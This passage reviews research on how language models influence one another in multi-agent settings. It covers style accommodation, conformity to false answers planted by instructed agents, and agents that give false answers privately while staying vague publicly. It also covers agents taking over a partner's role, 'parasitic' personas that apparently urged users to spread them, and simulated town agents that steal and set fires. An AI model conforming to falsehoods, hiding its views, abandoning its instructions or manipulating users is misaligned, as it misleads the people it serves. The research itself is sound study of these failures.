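Length also complicates comparisons of grammar. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalyzed the everyday conversations from the same study by breaking each message into grammatical rules, such as a verb followed by two noun phrases ("sent her a letter"). All 16 models reused more rules from the preceding message than from a random message in another conversation, and the assistants overlapped with the preceding message more than the human replies did. But assistants' replies contain more rules than base models' replies, so they also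 overlap more with unrelated messages. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of rules, the assistants' odds of reusing a given rule were about 40 percent lower than the base models'. Eberstadt notes that even the comparison with random messages doesn't separate grammatical influence from staying on topic.

The best evidence from real use comes from Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, which covers WildChat conversations in eight languages. Blevins measured each side separately. If A writes first and B replies, B's convergence on a feature t, such as using a pronoun, is

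P(B's reply has t | A's message has t) − P(B's reply has t)

so a speaker who uses many pronouns regardless of the partner scores zero. This avoids the quantifier problem. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 on function words (pronouns, articles, prepositions and the like), about twice its users' 0.035. On nouns it scored 0.442 and the users 0.141. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other in the human conversations that Blevins used for comparison.

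The noun result is less clear evidence about style than its size suggests, because a user who asks about a contract will get an answer that mentions contracts. Blevins includes only nouns that have synonyms, but this removes only some of these cases. The function words are better evidence because they depend less on the subject. Every conversation in the sample was with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though, so newer assistants may behave differently.

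Not every feature of style converges. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) found no statistically significant convergence in sentence complexity between people and language models in conversation, at least when it compared both sides on the same measure. Two of its three sets of task-oriented dialogues between humans did show clear convergence. A model can adopt a user's vocabulary while its sentences stay as long and complex as before.

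### Two models that can both move

People in these studies changed their style less than the models they talked to did. When two models talk, both may change a lot, and a single number for how similar they have become doesn't show how much each one changed. Suppose a score from 0 to 20 measures how ornate a text is, and model A normally writes at 4 and model B at 12.

| Outcome | A ends at | B ends at | Final gap | A's change | B's change |
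|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model moves toward the other | 10 | 12 | 2 | +6 | 0 |
| Both move | 7 | 9 | 2 | +3 | −3 |
| Both fall into a loop | 18 | 18 | 0 | +14 | +6 |

The first two outcomes end with the same gap between the models. In the third, the models are more alike than in the first two, but neither has adopted the other's normal style. To tell the outcomes apart, an experimenter has to measure how far each model has moved from its starting point.

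Tian's handoffs can produce only the first outcome, since the earlier author never reads the later replies. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, let both sides respond. They gave copies of one model 17 "language personas" (instructions to write in a particular way) and had every pair of personas discuss what makes a day a good day. They ran the experiment once with GPT-4o and once with the small model Llama-3-8B.

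For each grammatical rule used in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, then repeated the check with a speaker from an unrelated conversation. With GPT-4o, the odds of a match were about 22 percent higher within a conversation than between unrelated ones, close to the 26 percent in a set of human telephone calls. Llama adapted more, but it is uncertain how much more because the paper gives its coefficient as 0.364 in the text (44 percent higher odds) and 0.505 in a table (66 percent).

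All the speakers were copies of the same model, so if their persona instructions lost influence over time, they would all return to the same default style and grow more alike without affecting each other. That can't explain the higher odds within conversations, because it would raise the match with speakers from unrelated conversations just as much. In a second result, from about 500 conversations per model between one pair of personas, the two speakers' use of grammar became steadily more similar from one section to the next. Kandra and colleagues attribute this to continuous adaptation, but fading instructions would produce the same gradual change and could explain part of it.

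When two different models talk, each may also move toward the other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. A model debating itself tended toward an endpoint characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Debates between two different models usually ended somewhere in between. This result is consistent with both models moving, but also with neither moving, because the average of their positions could fall in between either way. Each model's path therefore has to be measured separately. The measurements also combine meaning, stance and manner of discussion, so they cover more than style.

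### Falling into a loop

The third outcome is the easiest to see. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo (12B parameters) and Llama 2 (13B). They started each conversation with one sentence, then let the models alternate until each had produced 25 outputs. They judged that 35 of the 50 conversations became repetitive. One that began with train stations at night moved on to coffee shops, and then to a list of local places the speaker liked to go: the grocery store, the pharmacy, the post office, the bank.

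One model produced a repetitive passage, the other continued it, and from then on each read little except repetition. Neither had imposed its style on the other. The repetition was unlikely to stop because each model received only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens long, and no instructions. Once that output was a list, the context contained nothing else. A bot on a chat server usually has hundreds of earlier messages and a system prompt, so the rate of 35 in 50 is weak evidence about group chats.

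Maiti and colleagues also report no run in which a single model continues its own text, so the loops may not require two models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran conversations among three copies of a model for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic and no outside input. The vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings stayed narrow. One model working alone also moved away from its starting point early and then slowed down, and Kong and colleagues conclude that interaction between models may not be necessary for this pattern. Narrowing of meaning is milder than a verbatim loop, so their result doesn't settle whether the loops Maiti and colleagues saw depend on having two models. A single-model control in that experiment would.

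Assistant models also fall into loops. Kandra and colleagues excluded 12 of their 136 GPT-4o conversations and one Llama conversation because they ended in repeating patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes versions of OLMo that fell into two-message loops of empty assistant phrases between turns 2 and 11. Studies of accommodation have to exclude such conversations because a loop would otherwise count as near-perfect adaptation.

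### Who moves more

The evidence is patchy. Blevins found that ChatGPT adapts to its users more than they adapt to it. The most direct comparison between models comes from Tian, who also had commercial models continue text that local models had started. The two commercial models seem harder to influence. Sonnet moved 3.98 logits toward the earlier author and Sol moved 0.21, while local models in the second position moved by 6.8 to 12.9.

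Classifier logits measure this imperfectly, however. They show how much more probable one author has become, which depends on how sharply the classifier separates those two models as well as on how much the writing changed. Across all combinations of earlier author and second model, Tian explained 62 percent of the variation in the neural score by giving each model one number for how strongly it influences others and another for how easily it is influenced. With the word and character sequences, the same approach explained only 32 percent. A ranking of models by susceptibility would therefore depend partly on the choice of classifier.

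nyxwrites' *Who Picks Up Whose Voice* (2026), a blog post, proposes that the system prompt decides the matter. On this view, a model with detailed persona instructions has a voice to hold on to, while one with a short, generic prompt takes its voice from the conversation and moves toward its partner. This is a conjecture. Its author offers no data, and one of the two findings behind it is a misreading: the post cites *Do language models accommodate their users?* as showing that users adapt to models, which that study didn't measure.

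The post describes an easy way to test the conjecture. Two copies of one model get system prompts of different length and detail and talk to each other, and the experimenter measures how far each moves from its initial style. The copy with the shorter, less detailed prompt should move further, and the gap should grow as the prompts differ more. Each copy should also talk to a duplicate of itself for the same number of turns, so that the experimenter can subtract any drift that occurs without a partner who writes differently. Kandra and colleagues already had each of their 17 personas talk to itself, to check that the personas differed. They used those conversations only to compare the personas with one another, but the conversations could also serve as baselines for measuring which speaker in each pair moved more toward the other's style.

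## Do claims and decisions pass from model to model?

In the museum chat, B planned a visit around the false closing time and A wrote a timetable that ended at five, but neither repeated the claim that the museum closes at five. A model can therefore act on a claim without repeating it. It can also repeat a claim in the chat but answer differently when asked privately. A transcript records what each model said and some of what it did, but not what it would have answered in private.

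It is also hard to say what "in private" means for a model. The weights don't change during a discussion, so a new request with an empty history gets the answer the model would have given before the discussion began. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) uses such a request before a discussion starts, to record each agent's starting opinion. To find out what the discussion did to a model, an experimenter has to add a question to a copy of the history, which includes everything the other models wrote, without showing the others its answer. Below, "private answer" means an answer of this second kind.

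### A unanimous group with the wrong answer

Most experiments on claims adapt a 1950s test by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. In the version for language models, researchers write the other participants' answers, so influence can run only one way, as it does in a handoff.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 3,299 multiple-choice questions to 11 models, first alone and then after six scripted peers had answered. Sometimes the peers were wrong from the start. In other trials, they answered five earlier questions correctly before they all gave the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is

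CR = (questions right alone but wrong with peers) / (questions right alone)

GPT-4o's rate was 24.4 percent with peers who were wrong from the start and 37.9 percent with peers who had first been right. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rates were 10.0 and 15.3 percent. With peers who were wrong from the start, Qwen2-7B's rate was 95.3 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for the 72B version.

These rates overstate the peers' influence because they count every new error, including wrong answers that no peer gave. A model may also get a question wrong the second time for reasons unrelated to its peers. The highest average rate, 47.2 percent, came from trials in which the peers had been wrong before but were right at the end. Models that erred in those trials had moved away from the group's answer, so the peers influenced them, but they were hardly conforming.

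Asking one question many times avoids much of this problem. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six current models, among them GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill a blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. They then offered each model pairs of words (plus two fillers) as multiple-choice options, again 100 times, with and without a list of other participants who had all picked the word that the model chose less often. The conformity shift is

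Δ_n = s_n − s_0

where s_n is the share of trials in which the model chose that word after reading n peers' answers, and s_0 is its share without peers.

When the model had itself written the peers' word in at least 5 of the 100 open trials, one peer raised the word's share by 22 percentage points and ten peers raised it by 49. For words the model had never written, the shift with ten peers was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favorite, 24 if it was moderately close, and zero if it was far away. Adding peers beyond five made little difference. With ten peers and a word the model had already used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

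In many of these sentences more than one word fits, so a model can often follow the group without choosing a wrong word. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that peers sway a model's choice between plausible answers than that they override what it knows. The museum example is similar, because no model in the chat knew the closing time and five o'clock was plausible.

When each question has one correct answer, models resist more. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, confronted 12 open-weight models with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to it in 13.3 percent of trials, and in 6.7 percent when they reasoned step by step first. The rate fell to 4.2 percent when the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and the peers in "Group Green", although the groups meant nothing, and to 6.9 percent when the peers supposedly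 came from another company's model family. The names beside the messages in a channel may therefore affect how far a claim spreads.

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference. So one correct model among several wrong ones may help less than the human experiments suggest.

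### Public statements and private answers

Scripted peers give their answers once, but models in a chat can repeat a claim many times, and those that accept it can pass it on. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents were told to keep arguing for a particular false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents the question.

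Without an instructed agent, 0.6 percent of ordinary agents ended with the false answer. With one instructed agent, 44.8 percent did, and with three, 60.5 percent did. The models rarely gave these answers before any discussion, so the discussion must have caused nearly all of the change. Nine ordinary agents facing one instructed agent did only slightly better than a single ordinary agent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

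Most of the effect didn't appear in the agents' public messages. With three instructed agents, the others gave the false answer in private after 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. In a discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born (Amsterdam), an agent named Grace had already answered "Orchies" in private but in the chat only asked why the others' answers differed.

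In experiments like Asch's, the people who went along with the group mostly did so only in public and privately kept their own view. Part of the reversed pattern could be an artifact, since agents have to answer the private question but can stay vague in a chat message. The language model that labeled the messages may also have missed implicit agreement. But agents with the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9 percent of their turns, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3 percent of theirs, so the freedom to stay vague can't fully explain the pattern.

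The private answers might also have been summaries of the discussion rather than the agents' own views. To check, Huang and colleagues asked the same agents a new question at the same point, this one specifically about their own view. The agents kept 86.4 percent of their false answers.

Huang and colleagues also report that an agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9 percent when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66 percent when at least five had. Some of this rise is probably contagion among the ordinary agents, but some may occur because certain false answers are easier to accept than others. When a false answer is easy to accept, many agents would switch at about the same time even if they read only the instructed agents' messages.

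A model that gives a false answer in private may still have the correct information. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. In this example, the model first answers Madrid, then scripted peers all say Rome, and nobody writes the middle step, "Spain". As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou used a tool that translates its activations into likely words, and checked whether the original middle step ranked in the top 100. Among agents that had given in to the peers, it ranked there more often than an unrelated entity did in three of the four models, and in all four when the researchers hid the agent's first answer.

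Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. A model can work out "Spain" from the question regardless of what it then writes. The finding still shows that giving in does not always erase the information behind the right answer.

Qwen3.5-4B was also swayed far more often when its first answer was hidden, on 89 percent of questions compared with 8 percent when the answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in Gemma. In most group chats, a model reads someone else's answer before stating its own, which is closer to the hidden-answer condition.

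Asking a model afterwards why it agreed reveals little about how much the group influenced it. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases where they had gone along with the group, Llama3-70B reported the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. Both samples contained only answers that had changed in the peers' direction or under misleading peers, so the gap probably reflects how the models explain themselves more than how the group affected them.

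*Phantom Consensus* (2026) recorded each agent's private decision, then gave the agents ambiguous public signals from their peers. Across nine models, agents sometimes abandoned their own reliable judgments for a group opinion that the group's private decisions didn't support.

### Choices without arguments

Decisions can also spread when the models exchange no messages. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models judge 48 newly generated songs from titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For every model, 1,440 agents did this without information about the others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and half of these groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

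All the groups started with zero recommendations and had no contact with one another. Groups running on the same model ended up with different hits when agents saw the counts, although two halves of the same population recommended nearly the same songs in the same proportions without them. For all 13 models, when the counts also set the order, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Someone who saw only one group could easily mistake its most recommended song for the one the model generally recommends most.

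Hashemi and colleagues also compared the models with the people in a 2006 music experiment. Most models moved further from their independent choices than people did, although GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs appeared in order of popularity. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real songs and chose which to download.

### The naming game

The songs differed in appeal, so the agents had some reason to prefer one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) removed that reason in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, where 24 copies of one model play a naming game and choose among ten equally good letters.

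In each interaction, the software picks two agents at random. Each reads the rules, the ten letters in random order, and a record of up to five of its past interactions, with both players' choices and the points it earned. Each then picks a letter without seeing the other's current pick. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. The software then adds the result to their records. The prompt never mentions a larger group.

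An agent has no record in its first interaction, so if agents choose each letter with equal probability, a pair matches about one time in ten. After a match, an agent almost always keeps its letter. After a failure, it usually switches to the letter its partner used. A letter that by chance becomes slightly more common produces more matches and appears in more records, so more agents choose it. Agents running three of the four models tested settled on a single shared letter by round 15, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

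Over many games, some letters won much more often than others, although interchangeable letters should win equally often. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With no record of earlier interactions, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. It chose M 48.7 percent of the time after one interaction and 56.3 percent after two.

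The table shows the lean. X stands for either letter, and a model that treated the letters alike would have equal numbers in both columns.

| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing X when X is M | Chance of choosing X when X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures, the partner having used X in the second | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| A match on the other letter, then a failure against X | 0.936 | 0.841 |
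| A failure, then a match on X | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Two matches on X | 0.999 | 0.989 |

After two failures, the agent usually switches to M when its partner used M, but switches to Q less than half the time when its partner used Q. The eight memories are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives the 56.3 percent. From then on, M comes up more often in successful interactions, and M's lead grows until every agent uses M.

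The group thus has a bias that its members don't show when tested alone. The members are still biased in that each responds unequally to equivalent histories, but a test with an empty history can't detect this.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a settled convention. They gave every agent a record containing only one letter and introduced a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. When an ordinary agent meets one of them, it loses points and adds the new letter to its record. The whole group switches if the minority is above a threshold size; otherwise, the old convention survives alongside it.

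The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group started with. It could be as low as 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in 48, and as high as 67 percent for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B abandoned its weaker letter even with no committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

These agents earned points for matching, so copying a partner was sensible, and no answer could be false. The game is good evidence that a decision can spread between members of a group through their histories, but it can't show whether the decision would have spread more slowly if answers could be true or false.

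### Trusting too much and too little

When facts matter in a group, a model has to decide which speakers to trust. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of this with Claude models. In one, a model makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The model gets no warning that a scout may be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest scout's report. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85 percent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

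The other test is a hidden profile, a task that psychologists introduced in 1985 to study how groups pool information. Suppose four models must choose between a museum and a gallery. All four know the same two points in the museum's favor, and each knows one point in the gallery's favor that the others don't. The museum looks better to each model alone. Together they know four points for the gallery and two for the museum, but they can see this only if they share what the others don't know.

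Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind per model, each with four agents that discussed two options and then voted. A majority voted for the better option in about 85 percent of episodes with Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36 percent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the task wasn't too hard. If a tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would succeed in 5 of 16 episodes, or 31 percent, which is better than some of these groups did.

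The result doesn't show whether the informed agents kept quiet or the others ignored them, though people do both. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of the human experiments found that groups spent far more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) provides 65 such tasks for language models, some taken from the human experiments and others generated by software. Some evidence also suggests that a lone informed model gives in to the others. In the debates analyzed in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents most often dropped a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

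In both the scout test and the hidden profile, one speaker reports something the others don't. A model does badly on the scout test if it believes too much, while a group does badly on the hidden profile if it believes too little. Training a model to discount such a speaker would protect it from the lying scout but make it worse at the hidden profile, and training it to defer would do the reverse. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust fixes both errors.

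The cases differ in whether the other agents could have known the truth. Honest scouts who cover the same route contradict the liar, whereas the other three agents in a hidden profile have no information about the fourth one's fact. A model would have to treat contradiction, but not silence, as a reason to doubt a claim. That is difficult in a group chat, where no agent has a list of who knows what.

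### One assertion or five

Repetition can mislead even perfectly rational speakers. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) describes the standard example, an information cascade. Suppose five speakers in turn say whether the museum closes at five or six. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time and hears everyone before them. If the first two both say five, the third should say five even if their own clue points to six, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third speaker's answer, and the fifth learns nothing from the third's or the fourth's.

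If all five speakers say "five", the probability that they are right depends on where their answers came from:

| Source of the five answers | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| Five independent clues | 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.99 |
| Two clues, followed by a cascade | 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84 |
| One clue that four speakers repeat | 0.70 |

The channel would look the same in all three cases. Five models that assert the same thing may be one assertion repeated, and their number alone says little about whether it is true. (Similar models can also make identical choices before any contact, which is a separate problem.)

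Models may agree because someone gave them good evidence. If B posts a link to the museum's opening hours, the others should agree with B. Psychologists call this informational influence, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes it from conformity under social pressure. Experimenters can separate the effects of evidence and of others' answers by withholding one at a time.

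Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer exam questions separately. Where the agents disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions. The agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they saw nothing from their peers, 47 percent when they saw their peers' answers, and 51 percent when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes that might be credited to discussion would therefore have happened without it.

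Peers' answers still had an effect when no argument came with them. Among agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29.3 percent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. Some of these agents might have switched anyway if they had reconsidered alone again. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

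Even a bare answer provides some weak evidence, so some of this may be reasonable. But the agents' accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. When Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers, accuracy was 5.6 percent when none of the four peers was correct, 14.0 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were and 89.2 percent when three were. If the agents had judged mainly by the evidence in the question, their accuracy would have varied much less.

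In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) also showed agents their peers' reasoning without the final answer. How much the answer and the reasoning each mattered depended on the model. They also interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answer during debate, this forced answer already matched the new one 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent when they changed it after reconsidering alone. The reasoning in a reply may therefore come after the decision, so it isn't proof that the agent weighed the evidence.

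The same tests would take a few extra requests in the museum chat. An experimenter could give each model the museum's opening hours in a separate request, without the others' messages. If all five still agree, the opening hours are enough to explain their agreement. The experimenter could then remove the opening hours and test the models with and without A's sentence. If they agree on five o'clock only when they see that sentence, their agreement comes from A.

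## Do personas and moods pass from model to model?

Suppose that C, besides typing in lower case, calls itself a tired old museum guard, expects every outing to go wrong, and says so in each message. After 20 messages, D is predicting queues and rain. D may have copied some of C's phrases or believed C's forecast for the day. For this to be persona contagion, D would have to describe itself differently or show different traits or conduct, and the change would have to carry over to tasks unrelated to the museum.

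An experimenter can test this by copying the history at that point and adding an unrelated request, such as advice on a job offer. If D still predicts disaster, its persona has changed, at least while C's messages remain in the context. The experimenter also needs a comparison in which D reads the same plans without C's character, and several separate runs, since one gloomy conversation could be chance. A mood is a milder shift in the emotional tone of a model's replies, and may fade after a few turns.

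Personas don't always carry over. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a conversation in which the assistant became a god, its answers about chakras collapsed, but its answers about general science barely changed. In Tian's handoffs, though, a little of the borrowed style survived a change of task, so the experimenter has to score D's advice, not its style.

The available evidence is of several kinds, and each shows something different. A participant's recollection shows that they noticed something. A saved log shows what each model wrote and in what order, but not what it would have written in a conversation with different models. Repeated runs show how often a change occurs. To show that another model's messages caused the change, an experimenter has to remove or alter those messages.

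### Reports from servers

The best-known reports come from ampdot, who described refusals and personalities spreading between bots in Act I. These are recollections, and outsiders had little chance to check them against logs. Screenshots wouldn't have helped much, because they contain only the messages someone chose to capture, without the system prompts or the rest of the history.

Even a complete log would be hard to interpret. Keltham and January shared a model, so if they came to sound alike, they may only have been returning to the same default. But if several characters run on a base model and one of them writes most of a channel, the model will probably continue in that character's manner, much as it would continue a novel. That is contagion, but it is less surprising than an assistant giving up the persona it acquired in training.

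A model that reads another model's refusal may become more cautious in general, or it may only treat that particular request as objectionable. Testing it with a sensitive but harmless question on another subject would help distinguish the two.

### Personas in pasted text

A persona can also move between models that never share a channel, if a person copies the text. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes characters that arose mostly in ChatGPT, talked at length about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and got their users to spread them. Users passed on "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such a character in a new conversation, and "spores", collections of information that define a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez found it fairly common for users to move a persona to another model, often apparently at the persona's suggestion.

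Lopez had set out to study people who became psychotic after using chatbots, and looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few after that, and then a surge in early April. The evidence is mostly what users chose to post, and the personas wrote much of it. Lopez found few transcripts and had only circumstantial evidence that most cases began with GPT-4o.

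Cases collected this way can't show how often a seed works, because someone who pasted a seed into a chatbot and got an ordinary answer had little reason to post about it. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got a persona with "the right sort of vibe" about half the time. The experiment is useful, but it rests on one person's impression. A stricter version would also try equally mystical text that describes no persona, and then ask the model for something mundane in both cases.

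A seed also describes the character it is meant to produce, so a model that plays the part is following a persona prompt, just as it would be if a person had written the seed. When another model wrote the seed, this fits the definition of contagion, but it is weak evidence that personas spread through ordinary conversation. Lopez goes further and treats the persona as the agent, with the model as its substrate. That view would be more convincing if a persona moved to a new model and kept traits that the pasted text didn't mention.

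The personas may also resemble one another for reasons other than copying. Lopez reports that GPT-4o produced them without any seed, and thinks an update OpenAI released on March 27 most likely triggered the April surge. An update that reaches all users at once could give many of them similar personas even if they exchanged no text. Lopez also believes the "spiritual bliss" observed in Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is the same phenomenon. If so, models from two companies may produce these themes because of something in their training.

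### Taking on the partner's role

A persona change is easier to see in a negotiation, because the experimenter has assigned each side a role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one model act as a customer and another as a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller. In one hotel booking, the customer proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

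The study covered more than 2,500 conversations, with at least ten runs of each configuration. Agents took on their partner's role in 5 to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of sale. On average, the switch happened between the seventh and eighth turns. GPT-4o labeled the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1 percent of a sample of 150. Even when the prompt told the customer agent that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's business, Gemini 2.5 Flash took on its partner's role in about two-thirds of conversations.

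Customer agents slipped into the seller's role more often than sellers slipped into the customer's. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this may be because business roles are more common in training data. Assistant models also learn to serve whoever is asking, much as a hotel clerk does, so a customer agent that stopped following its instructions might drift toward this default whatever its partner wrote. Pairing two customers would help show whether the seller's role spreads from the partner or is a default. If it spreads by contagion, both agents should remain customers, but if agents return to a default, one of them should start offering rooms. The default probably isn't the whole explanation, because most models slipped much less in conversations between a doctor and a patient, even though a doctor is also a helpful expert.

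Some of these agents may have lost track of which lines were their own. In *SPASM* (2026), which generates dialogues between agents with personas, agents often took on their partner's role when the software only joined the earlier messages together. Formatting the history differently eliminated the problem. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced the rate to 9 percent in GPT and Claude Sonnet models by making each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply. If small changes to the format can keep an agent in its role, the agents that switched probably hadn't acquired a lasting new character. The conversations ended once the two sides had a deal, so it is unclear whether a customer would have gone on acting like a seller in another task.

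### A crowd that catches alarm

Moods are easier to measure, because a model can output a mood as a pair of numbers. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds of 10 to 26 people and had a language model decide what each person felt.

About every three seconds, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives one agent's personality, current feelings and recent memories, along with a description of what it can see and hear. The model returns a new valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and a new arousal (how activated the agent is), each between −1 and 1. It also chooses a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving. The software then moves the agent's feelings halfway to the new values:

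new feeling = 0.5 × old feeling + 0.5 × value returned by the model

The other agents perceive only the behavior, never the numbers.

Durupinar placed 26 agents in a lane 80 meters long and started an alarm by giving the four at one end a valence of −0.85, an arousal of 0.85 and a very neurotic personality. An agent counted as alarmed when its valence was below 0 and its arousal above 0.35. Over 30 runs, the alarm traveled down the lane at about one meter per second, weakening as it went. It reached 97 percent of the agents within 12 meters of the four, but 15 percent of those about 50 meters away.

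Durupinar then ran the same 20 crowds with some or all of the agents' behavior hidden from the others. Ordinary agents were in the alarmed range at 60 percent of their updates when all behavior was perceptible, and at 9 percent when all of it was hidden. The figure was 48 percent with only sounds perceptible, 31 percent with only gestures and 16 percent with only faces. Sounds had the largest effect because a scream carries 20 meters in every direction, while agents can see a face only within 8 meters and in front of them.

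This is good causal evidence that perceiving the neighbors produced most of the alarm, but it is less informative about group chats. The model is instructed to role-play a person in a crowd and then given a description of people screaming nearby, and Durupinar acknowledges that this design builds in some influence. The software also writes each agent's current valence and arousal into its next prompt, which helps a mood last. On a chat server, a mood would have to persist through the messages alone.

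A crowd can also panic without catching the mood from anyone in particular. In another experiment, Durupinar gave every agent the same ambiguous alarm and seeded no panic. Agents were in the alarmed range at 30 percent of updates when their average neuroticism was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 92 percent when it was 0.9. In the most neurotic crowds, agents were already in that range at a third of updates during the first tenth of the run, before panic had much time to spread. Likewise, the bots in a channel may all be anxious because they have similar system prompts.

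A calm minority reduced alarm only slightly. Durupinar replaced two or four members of a 24-agent crowd with agents that were sociable, conscientious and hard to upset, and seeded one other agent with panic. The calm agents stayed composed and called out reassurance at nearly every update. Among the remaining agents, the share of alarmed updates was 77 percent with no calm agents, 75 percent with two and 69 percent with four. The drop may be partly because there were fewer ordinary agents to pass on the alarm.

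Agents didn't always take on the emotion they saw. At a crowded gate, angry provocateurs made a crowd of disagreeable agents angrier, but an average crowd reacted mostly with fear.

Whether alarm spread depended on the model. When Durupinar used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini instead of Gemini, no ordinary agent became alarmed in any of 20 runs. But the four seeded agents expressed alarm at only 3 percent of updates, compared with 98 percent under Gemini, so the others had almost nothing to catch. GPT-4o mini evidently doesn't sustain alarm in this role, but on a server with several models, it might still catch alarm from one that does.

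### Five towns with different models

Conduct is better evidence of a persona than a reported feeling. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) recorded how agents behaved in five simulated towns over 15 days. Each town began with ten agents that had the same roles, rules and resources. The agents could talk, publish and vote on laws. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set buildings on fire, which their instructions described as crimes. In each of four towns, a single model ran all the agents. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two agents each, and Grok and Gemini ran three each.

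| Model | Agents alive at the end of its own town | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues call the differences between the last two columns "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

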